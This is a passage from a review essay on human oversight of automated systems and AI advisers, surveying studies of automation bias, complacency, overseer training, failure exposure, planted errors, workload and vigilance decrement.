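Experience with the task that the machine performs seems to be more useful. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions, and other studies had similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents, doctors still in specialist training, on written breast-imaging cases that came with an AI's estimate of risk. The more senior residents had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). If junior residents showed the bias in half of their decisions,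 senior residents would show it in about 8% of theirs. The true difference could be much smaller because the sample was small, and the researchers call for larger studies to confirm it.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. These figures overstate how often either group followed the label, because they include questions that people would have got wrong without any AI. The difference between the groups was no longer significant when the AI gave written reasons for its suggestion.

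None of these studies assigned experience at random, and senior people may differ from junior ones in ability as well as hours worked. Still, they suggest that overseers gain more from practice at judging cases themselves than from more time working with a machine that is nearly always right.

Some people may be prone to complacency however much they practice. Gawron describes a 2001 NASA experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues had 40 students monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks manually. Students who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure the potential for complacency did worse at monitoring. But they did worse at one of the manual tasks too, and scores on the questionnaire correlated at 0.71 with scores on another about everyday lapses of attention. The complacency questionnaire may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general rather than people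 who trust machines too much.

### Teaching overseers about the machine's limits

An overseer who overestimates a machine will check it too little. Briefings on automation bias, AI-literacy courses and lists of known faults all try to correct that estimate. A plain warning achieves little. The AutoCAMS operators received one, and many still followed the aid's first false diagnosis.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a fuller explanation. Some high-school seniors read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, while a control group did not. Both groups then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this share.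 It did make students more likely to disregard correct advice, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, helps to explain how a lesson can backfire like this. It distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence of an error the person needs before rejecting an output. A lesson that only makes people more suspicious lowers their criterion, so they reject more outputs, both right and wrong. To catch more errors without rejecting more good outputs, they need better sensitivity. The text on ChatGPT seems to have made students warier without teaching them how to spot a wrong answer to a maths puzzle.

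General suspicion does the most harm when the machine is usually right. Suppose 4% of outputs are wrong, and a warning raises the overseer's rejection rate by five percentage points for both right and wrong outputs. In 1,000 outputs, the overseer stops 2 more of the 40 wrong ones but also rejects 48 more of the 960 right ones. In most offices, stopping 2 more errors would not justify rejecting 48 more correct outputs.

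A longer and more practical course had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they go wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

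| What pupils did | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils from the workshop rejected more of the poor prompts and slightly more of the good ones. The increase was not significantly larger for poor prompts, so this is only weak evidence that they were better at telling the two apart. They were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers scored modestly higher.

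The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who attended both may have been keener. The comparison of follow-up questions covers only pupils who had accepted a poor prompt, and the workshop affected which pupils did so. The workshop also didn't try to teach pupils to verify facts against outside sources, which is a large part of an overseer's job.

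Organisations often evaluate courses like these by asking participants what they have learned. Clerc and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this, because pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. A rise in such ratings can also conceal differences between skills. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise and found that the treatment group scored higher than a control group on a scale of AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4). The lead was clear on items about data, AI concepts and programming, but the two groups scored almost the same on the item about recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 against 5.42).

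More specific lessons could help overseers tell when a model is likely to be wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied a method that Mozannar and colleagues tried in 2023. The method searches a model's past errors for the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, then teaches people not to use it for those. In the 2023 work, these lessons improved people's accuracy when they classified images with a vision model's help, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model's help.

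Stringham and colleagues use two quantities to decide whether a group of questions is worth a lesson:

- coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A lesson with low coverage does not address most errors, and one with a low error ratio teaches people to distrust answers that are mostly right. The researchers required an error ratio of at least 0.5, so the model gets at least one in three questions in the group wrong. At that minimum, a person who refused every answer in the group would still lose two right answers for each wrong one avoided.

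On a set of school maths problems, the language model GPT-3.5 had five groups that met this standard, and they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who learned the lesson about GPT-4o perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. Both models are now old. If better models generally make fewer errors that fall into obvious groups, these lessons will help less as models improve, and overseers will need a new one each time the model changes.

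Automated methods for finding these groups gave mixed results, which could explain the earlier failure with exam questions. But Stringham and colleagues also think the 2023 work measured the wrong outcome. In their own user study, lessons helped people anticipate when a model would fail, but this benefit did not show up in the combined accuracy of person and model. They point out that someone may be right to distrust an answer and still be unable to find a better one. Anticipating an error is enough if the overseer can pass the case to a specialist, but an overseer who has to settle the case also needs to know the subject.

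### Trials of trained physicians

Studies of physicians seem to offer evidence on a much longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians, and for the other half put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

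Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

Bad advice still misled these physicians after twenty hours of training. But the trial does not show how much the training helped, because there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The course may have halved the harm from the errors or made no difference to it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some physicians to the course and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Puppart and Aru's trial has this kind of comparison, but it tested a short text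 on school students.

The 14-point gap also reflects both over-reliance and a lack of correct advice. Physicians in the error-free group had correct advice on all six cases, while the others had it on only three. A physician who spotted every error would still have had to solve the three cases with errors without help. If both groups did equally well where the advice was correct, the group given errors averaged about 62% on those three cases, but the trial cannot show what the same physicians would have scored with no advice.

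*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, offers a rough comparison. The researchers gave half of 60 AI-trained physicians access to a language model. Among the 58 who completed the study, those with access scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. If the cases in the two trials were similarly difficult, physicians given wrong advice did better than those given none. However, the comparison is across separate trials, and the flawed recommendations may still have contained some useful reasoning.

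The paper on the earlier trial concludes that its result underscores the need for AI education. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of access to the model rather than of education. Comparing it with the trial that Sánchez describes, in which access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points, doesn't isolate the effect of education either. Physicians without the model scored 74% in that trial and 43% in the earlier one, so the Pakistani physicians had far more to gain. Even with training and access, they scored 11.5 points below the model working alone, which suggests that they rejected or failed to obtain some of its good answers.

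A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to the display for physicians who had already taken such a course. The 72 AI-trained physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were flawed. Those who also saw accuracy ratings for the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. Because all the physicians were trained, this trial too leaves the effect of the training unknown.

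### Training attention

An overseer who knows all the machine's faults may still miss one while attending to something else. Gawron reports that in Jones and Endsley's 1996 analysis of 143 aviation incidents, the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because people were distracted by other tasks.

*Variable-priority training* is meant to make people better at handling several tasks at once. The trainee does all the tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which matters most. The capsule operator might give priority to the carbon dioxide log for five minutes and the tank levels for the next five. People who simply practise a set of tasks may settle on one way of dividing their attention and stick to it. Changing the priorities makes them try several ways, so they learn which tasks they do worse with each one and how to switch between them.

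Metzger and colleagues (2000) tested whether this would reduce complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports only a trend in that direction, meaning the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. This result alone doesn't show whether the method works.

Variable-priority training may suit some lapses better than others. It teaches people how to shift their attention but gives them no new reason to check a machine that has never failed. An operator who is very good at switching between tasks may still decide, after a long run of correct diagnoses, that the graphs can wait. The training could do more for operators who look without taking in what they see. Teaching people where to look is probably not enough, since overlaying the displays did not restore monitoring in Duley and colleagues' experiment. Variable-priority training changes which task the trainee tries to do well, and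 this might affect what he notices as well as where he looks. The experiment by Metzger and colleagues is too inconclusive to show whether it does.

### Letting the machine fail in training

Overseers usually handle an automated system's first failure worse than later ones, which researchers call the *first-failure effect*. Until then they have seen only correct outputs, and one wrong output can considerably change their view of the machine. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their second AutoCAMS experiment that a failure affects later behaviour more strongly than a period of reliable operation does. Failure exposure is meant to let overseers experience the first failure in training.

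Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people on the simulated capsule. During training, they warned one group (the information group) that the diagnostic aid could be wrong. The other group (the experience group) learned this by seeing the aid misdiagnose two of ten training faults. All participants then operated the system with an aid that was correct for a time and then gave a wrong diagnosis. As in the later AutoCAMS experiments, the researchers compared the readings each person opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis.

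The experience group checked significantly more of the necessary readings than the information group, though still not all of them. This difference is the clearest evidence that any form of training changes how people oversee an automated aid, and it shows that seeing a failure has more effect than hearing that one is possible. Five of the 24 participants (21%) made the commission error of following the wrong diagnosis, and these errors were associated with high complacency.

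It is less certain whether exposure prevents commission errors. With 12 people in each group and five errors in total, the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had been in the same group. The improvement in checking does not settle the question, because people can open a reading without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The evidence supports them if "prevent" means "eliminate", but it does not rule out a useful reduction.

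The kind of failure trainees experience also matters. In a companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) exposed trainees to missed alarms, where the aid fails to report a fault. This training did not bring the same gain, and three-quarters of the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis.

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, compared the two kinds of failure. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. One group worked with automation that never failed, another with automation that detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and the third with automation that missed faults. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The groups trusted the automation to different degrees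 after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

People seem to learn to expect the particular failure they have met. An operator who has seen the alarm stay silent during a fault learns to check the gauges even when there is no alarm. When the alarm does sound and a diagnosis appears, the machine seems to be doing what it failed to do before, so the operator has little reason to doubt it. A course would therefore need to include every kind of failure that matters, but it can include only those that somebody has foreseen.

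The effect of exposure may also wear off, as the vanishing differences in trust suggest. To illustrate how quickly, suppose an overseer estimates the machine's error rate with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a short record. After *n* outputs, of which *k* were wrong, the estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Two wrong diagnoses out of ten give an estimate of 3/12, or 25%. If the machine then makes no mistakes, the estimate falls to 3/60, or 5%, after another 48 outputs. An overseer who reviews 100 outputs a week would reach that point midway through the first week.

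Real people do not calculate like this, and they may remember a vivid failure for longer. But the overseer in the model is not careless. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a training session with two errors in ten misled him about the error rate, and ordinary work corrects that impression. Trainers therefore face a conflict between showing failures often enough to be remembered and showing accurately how often they occur.

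Some people hardly react when automation fails. Gawron describes experiments by Riley (1996) in which participants could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. The share of students who used the automation did not fall after it had failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, proposes failure exposure for clinicians through simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. It also proposes that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the AI's output, and pause when that output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Clinicians can practise all of this on a course, but requiring the last two steps on a hospital ward would change the order of work, which is job redesign.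 The AutoCAMS experiments provide some support for the simulations, though nobody in them was treating a patient.

### Rare targets and planted ones

If the effect of encountering failures fades, an organisation can try to renew it. The best evidence for this comes from visual search experiments that involved no automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

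In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the rarity of targets had changed people's criterion but not their sensitivity. People could still tell targets from clutter, but they needed more evidence before they reported one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but interrupting the search with short periods of retraining worked. During retraining, targets were common and people found out after each image whether they had been right. They kept the better criterion for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

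This favours short and frequent refreshers over an annual course. However, a person who needs less evidence to report a target will also raise more false alarms. Needing less evidence only helps if the overseer can see some sign of the error. If a wrong output looks exactly like a right one, no change of criterion will distinguish them, and the overseer needs independent information to check the output against.

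Airport security builds refresher training into the job. *Threat image projection* software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags as screeners inspect them. The software notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if she flags the bag, and shows her what she missed if she lets it through.

This is partly training, because the screener practises on threats she would otherwise almost never see and gets immediate feedback. It is also job redesign, because targets become more frequent during live screening, she has to deal with each artificial one, and her supervisors get a continuous record of what she misses. Since the exposure never stops, she does not have to rely on remembering a lesson from months ago.

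In the capsule, the software would occasionally make the aid display a false diagnosis, and would cancel the repair order if the operator accepted it. Suppose the aid gets one in 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and the software plants a false one about once in every 50. The operator would then see wrong diagnoses about 20 times as often as before. If the results from visual search carry over to this work, he should miss fewer of the aid's real errors. He would also have good reason to stay suspicious, because wrong diagnoses would be more common.

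Planted errors also let an organisation measure how well its overseers perform. If its machine rarely fails, it has no other easy way of knowing whether they would notice a failure. If they catch 40 out of 50 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. This figure doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and it will be too high if overseers learn to recognise the planted ones by their appearance. The software must also withdraw every planted error that an overseer accepts, or the exercise will cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Airports also can't easily confirm that screeners who practise in this way catch more real bombs, because hardly any passengers carry one.

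## What happens when competing work is removed

Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators usually have other work to do while they monitor automation, such as talking on the radio, keeping logs and doing tasks that haven't been automated. Experiments strongly support taking some of that work away, because people who miss most automation failures when they are busy can catch nearly all of them when monitoring is their only task. But that result comes from short laboratory sessions, and it applies more clearly to noticing that a machine has stopped working than to checking its advice.

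### Busy and undistracted operators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In the first experiment, participants did three tasks at once for four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched engine gauges. When a gauge reading went out of range, an automated routine usually corrected it, and participants had to act only when it did not.

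The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. It stayed at 87.5% or 56.25% throughout for some participants and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those with variable reliability detected 82%. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The number of failures doesn't explain the gap, because the variable routine spent equal time at both levels and so failed about as often as the two constant ones did on average.

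In the second experiment, the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks. Participants then caught nearly every malfunction that the routine missed, whether its reliability was constant or variable. People with no special training could evidently tell when a gauge was out of range, so more instruction in reading gauges would have done little for the people who caught only a third of the failures.

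The two experiments used different people, so the comparison between busy and undistracted operators is not randomised. The researchers also removed both manual tasks together, which leaves open whether removing one would have been enough. Competing work alone did not cause the problem, since people with the variable routine were just as busy and still caught most failures. Monitoring was poor only when operators had a full set of tasks and the machine behaved consistently. No organisation would make its automation erratic to keep people alert, but it could return the automated task to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that this form of adaptive task allocation improved monitoring, in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

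### When failures are rarer

In the 1993 experiments, each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, so even the better automated routine missed one about every five minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants did a simple watching task, a more complex monitoring task, or the complex task along with other work.

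Participants with several tasks were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. Those who had only the complex monitoring task caught it equally often in both periods. This agrees with the earlier finding that people monitor better without competing work. But participants who had only the simple watching task also got worse over the half-hour, even though they had no competing work. Having only one task seems to help if the task takes some thought, but these results don't show that every overseer should have only one task.

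*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) describes an earlier, much longer experiment in which 40 students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half had a computer aid that flagged such pairs but missed two of the 24, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

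The aided students noticed 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed, and the unaided students noticed 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to depend on the aid and do worse than the others when it failed. The aid slowed students down at its first failure, when aided students took an average of 28 seconds to notice the pair and unaided students took 14. At the second failure, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to distinguish.

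The students had other tasks, such as reporting aircraft whose altitude reading had disappeared and deciding whether a pair was converging. But these tasks were all on the same radar screen, so they probably kept the students' attention on the aircraft rather than drawing it away. Thackray and Touchstone suggest another explanation. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, which may have motivated the students to keep looking.

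The experiment is too small to rule out a sizeable effect. At the second failure, 15 of the 20 aided students noticed the pair, compared with 16 of the 20 unaided students. With groups this small, the result is compatible with the aid lowering the detection rate by about 30 percentage points. Thackray and Touchstone warned against generalising to real systems that fail far less often, and thought that definitive answers might need long field studies with planted failures.

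### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation for these results is that busy people shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. A marker steered by joystick starts to drift as soon as the operator looks away, and he can see the error grow. Most of the time, he doesn't need to do anything about the gauges. Each glance at them immediately worsens his steering and usually brings no benefit, so he looks at them less often. Once the joystick and fuel tasks are gone, he can check the gauges with almost no effect on other work.

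Several findings fit this explanation, including the drop in radar scanning among the controllers who missed a conflict in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computational model from 2000 that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability and task complexity. This suggests the account is coherent, though a model can reproduce human behavior through a different mechanism.

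The pattern also appears in aviation incidents. In Jones and Endsley's analysis, which Gawron describes, distraction by other tasks accounted for more failures to monitor than either vigilance problems or over-reliance on automation. The data come from incident reports, and pilots may find it easier to report being busy than being inattentive. Gawron's example of task distraction is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. The crew were checking whether a landing-gear light had burnt out and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude.

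Removing competing work frees attention in a way that moving a display closer does not. In Duley and colleagues' overlay experiment, operators still had two tasks to think about after the screen was rearranged, because they still had to do the manual work.

### When not checking makes sense

If checking takes time from other work and almost never finds a problem, an operator who checks rarely may be making a reasonable choice. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the concept of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, they argue that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect a signal. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures.

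A simple model shows how much checking would be reasonable. Suppose an operator checks a system every *T* hours. Each check costs *c*, which includes whatever goes wrong with his other work while he makes it. The system fails λ times an hour on average, and a failure does harm *d* for each hour that nobody notices it. Checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the expected harm per hour is λ*dT*/2. The sum of the two is lowest when

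*T* = √(2*c* / λ*d*)

If the burden of a check equals 1 unit of harm, an unnoticed failure does 200 units of harm an hour, and the system fails once in 100 hours, the best interval between checks is one hour. If engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to ten hours. An operator who goes from hourly checks to one check a shift may therefore have responded correctly to a more reliable machine. The model assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it does not fit a driver who has two seconds to avoid a collision, for whom any interval between checks may be too long.

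The reply to Moray and Inagaki is to compare the operator's rate of checking with a normative rate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire, treats monitoring below that rate as part of the usual definition of complacency. It also notes that researchers have often measured complacency by whether people missed a failure or reacted slowly. However, an operator can miss a failure for reasons other than checking too seldom. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reports the criticism that the best sampling rate for supervisory work is very hard to define.

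Bagheri and Jamieson tried to define a standard for good monitoring in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applies this standard to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, so their poor detection was not simply the best they could do. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the pattern.

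Surprisingly, the best way to divide attention in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. The formula above gives a different answer because it assigns costs differently. The same operator can therefore be complacent by one reasonable standard and not by another. Standards are easier to set when someone has to confirm a particular diagnosis, as in the AutoCAMS experiments. For open-ended monitoring, the 33% detection rate is good evidence of a problem with the job, but it cannot show that the operators were at fault.

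Telling an operator to pay attention doesn't change his workload, the machine's reliability or the harm from a failure. If those were the reasons he checked so little, they still apply. The instruction can persuade him that failures matter more than he thought, which raises his estimate of *d*, but he then has to take time from his other duties to check more often. Removing some of those duties lowers *c*, the cost of a check. If other work accounts for three-quarters of that cost, removing it halves the best interval between checks.

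Instructions may work better when people have no competing work, as Thackray and Touchstone's explanation of their result suggests. A similar instruction often failed to protect the AutoCAMS operators, who had two other duties. The two experiments involved different tasks and kinds of failure, so the comparison is only suggestive. An experiment could test this by giving the same instruction to people with and without other duties.

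### Advice that takes effort to check

Even if the capsule operator no longer had to keep his log or check his connection, he might still accept a wrong diagnosis, because checking it is work in itself. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed this problem in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017). They found 40 papers, six of them from healthcare, on experiments in which people could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. Some of these papers reported automation bias in people with a single task, although many human factors researchers had believed that it occurred only when people had several.

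Those single tasks were usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they were hard to verify. Someone watching a gauge needs to see whether a pointer is within a range, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to find several test results, remember what each implies, and decide whether together they fit another disease better. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is associated with the *cognitive load* of a decision, the demand it makes on working memory and thought, and that having several tasks is only one source of that load.

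Lyell and Coiera acknowledge limits in their review. The studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and few tested whether people made significantly more errors with the automation than without it. The pattern across tasks also comes from comparing experiments that differed in much besides how much effort checking took. Still, the pattern helps reconcile the near-perfect detection in 1993 with the many errors in later studies of decision aids, since the 1993 participants only had to notice an out-of-range reading.

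Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera directly tested the link between cognitive load and automation bias in *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2018). They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for written patient scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. The system's safety alerts were correct in some scenarios, wrong in others, and absent in the rest. Some scenarios were simple and others complex, and the researchers expected the complex ones to increase the students' cognitive load and so lead to more errors from trusting the system.

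Complex scenarios increased the load, and alerts reduced it. But students who overlooked a prescribing error when the alerts were wrong or absent experienced a lower load than those who caught it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that the students who missed errors put too little thought into the task. If so, reducing someone's load won't necessarily improve their checking, because they also have to put the freed effort into the check.

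Catching the error may have caused the higher load, rather than the other way round, because a student who notices that two drugs interact dangerously has a new problem to solve. The experiment randomly varied the complexity of the scenarios but could not vary how much effort each student chose to make, so it can't separate the two explanations. The students also worked without the interruptions of a hospital ward, where lighter duties might matter more.

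In the formula for checking intervals, the burden of a check is the effort it takes plus the damage it does to other work. Removing all other work shortens the best interval by only 13% if effort makes up three-quarters of that burden, compared with 50% if damage to other work does. An organisation would therefore benefit from finding out which part is larger before reassigning an overseer's other duties. If effort is the larger part, the organisation may gain more by putting the relevant evidence on one screen.

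Removing other duties also does not reduce the amount of oversight work, so a person whose only job is approving an AI system's requests can still have too many to examine.

### Leaving the overseer with nothing to do

An overseer who has lost every other duty may have very little left to do. Norman Mackworth first studied the vigilance decrement in this situation. To find out why wartime radar operators missed signals, he had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Researchers have since observed the same decline in monitoring for computer intrusions, in partly automated train operation and in industrial process control.

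Automation does not remove this problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, points out that instruments may now find the targets, but people still have to watch for malfunctions or unusual events. These are often rarer than the targets were.

In Thackray and Touchstone's two-hour session, detection declined both with and without a computer aid. Every student noticed the pair of aircraft that the aid missed early in the session, but nine overlooked the later pair, five with the aid and four without it. If the two pairs had been equally easy to miss, the chance of all nine misses falling on the same pair would be 1 in 256. The later pair may have been harder to see, but students without the aid also took longer to find such pairs in general in the second hour (30.4 seconds) than in the first (19.8 seconds).

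Students still spotted missing altitude readings, which appeared as three Xs, about as quickly at the end as at the beginning. Thackray and Touchstone infer that long monitoring mainly impairs the detection of events that people have to work out rather than see directly. On a nine-point scale, the students' average boredom rose from 3.1 to 6.1 and their tiredness from 5.0 to 6.9. This happened even though an event of some kind occurred every three or four minutes, and an overseer who sees one event a day would have more reason to be bored.

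For *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler observed experienced airline pilots at routine monitoring duties and did not find the steady decline seen in laboratory studies. Other cockpit tasks often interrupted the pilots' monitoring, and they then missed things they should have noticed, which shows that competing work affects professional monitors too.

But when nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported that their minds wandered a great deal. They often saved their daydreaming for moments when their monitoring would not obviously suffer, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Self-reports of thoughts are an imperfect measure, and asking for them may change what people do. Even so, the pilots missed things after both interruptions and daydreaming, which makes it hard to believe that removing all competing work is ideal.

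Some people may cope worse than others with having little to do. In the NASA experiment that Gawron describes, scores for complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with scores for how easily people get bored. This suggests that organisations don't always assign quiet watches to the people who tolerate them best. It doesn't show that boredom causes complacency, since general inattention may underlie both.

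Removing rival tasks is therefore different from leaving someone idle. A rival task draws attention away from the machine, as the joystick did, but other activity can keep attention on it, as deciding which aircraft were converging probably did in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment. In the capsule, the designers could replace the connection check, which doesn't involve the system the operator is supervising, with a prediction of the next oxygen reading. He would be nearly as busy but would have to think about that system. Molloy and Parasuraman's results are consistent with this distinction, because their participants kept up their performance on a complex monitoring task but not on a simple one.

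Experiments are a poor guide to what happens when failures are extremely rare. In the laboratory, the automation fails every few minutes or, at the rarest, once or twice a session. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, refers to systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who watched such a system full-time for 40 years, about 70,000 hours, would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it fail. Participants in the single-task experiment may have detected nearly every failure partly because they kept finding failures, which rewarded them for looking. Nobody has shown that people would detect failures as well after years of watching a system that almost never fails.

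### Breaks, rotation and shorter watches

An organisation can limit an overseer's duties and the time spent on them. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour on the task with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in detection. He also found that a telephone message midway through a watch asking the person to do better restored detection for a while. The message's effect is evidence that instructions can help, but it was brief, and the people tested had only one task.

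Later experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people need rest or only a change of task. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported in *Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused* (2011) that people who switched twice to a quick memory task during a long, dull visual task maintained their detection performance, while others' performance declined. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), William Helton and Paul Russell compared rest with various other tasks in the middle of a watch and found that rest restored performance most. If a change of task is enough, a team can rotate between monitoring posts without losing working time, but if people need rest, moving from one screen to another may do little for them.

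European regulations apply this idea to airport security, normally limiting screeners to 20 minutes of continuous looking at X-ray images of cabin baggage. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested longer sessions with professional screeners in *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?* (2020) and did not find that detection fell over an hour. But screeners judge a new image every few seconds, so their work is closer to a complex task than to waiting for a pointer to jump. Even if the 20-minute limit is stricter than screeners need, 20 minutes could be too long for someone watching an autopilot.

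None of these studies measured whether people noticed automation failures, so it is uncertain how long an overseer's watch should be. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment gives only a rough indication, because their aid failed about 15 minutes into the session and did not fail again until near the end of the second hour. The misses could have begun at any point after the first failure. Detection was slower in the second hour, which is a reason to try changing overseers after about an hour on that kind of task.

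Rotation also has a drawback that was absent from the vigilance experiments. A control-room operator who takes over a plant has to learn what happened in the past few hours and which readings are already drifting, while someone who starts watching a blank dial needs no history. If the outgoing operator forgets to mention a slow leak, the incoming one may think the low tank level is normal. Changing operators every 30 minutes instead of every two hours raises the number of handovers in eight hours from four to 16.

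## What happens when the overseer's role is changed

An organisation can change how the overseer works with the machine without changing the overseer's other duties. For example, it might give part of the machine's task back to the overseer, or ask for the overseer's judgement before showing the machine's. Experiments have tested several such changes, and most reduce some errors under some conditions. However, they usually require extra effort or mean that the overseer no longer gets or uses some correct advice.

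### Giving the overseer some of the work

People can lose track of a task more easily when they only watch it, because a lapse in attention may cause no problems at first. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested this in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*. Under a proposal called "free flight", pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only if two aircraft were about to come too close. In a simulation, experienced controllers were better at detecting these conflicts when they directed the traffic than when they only monitored it.

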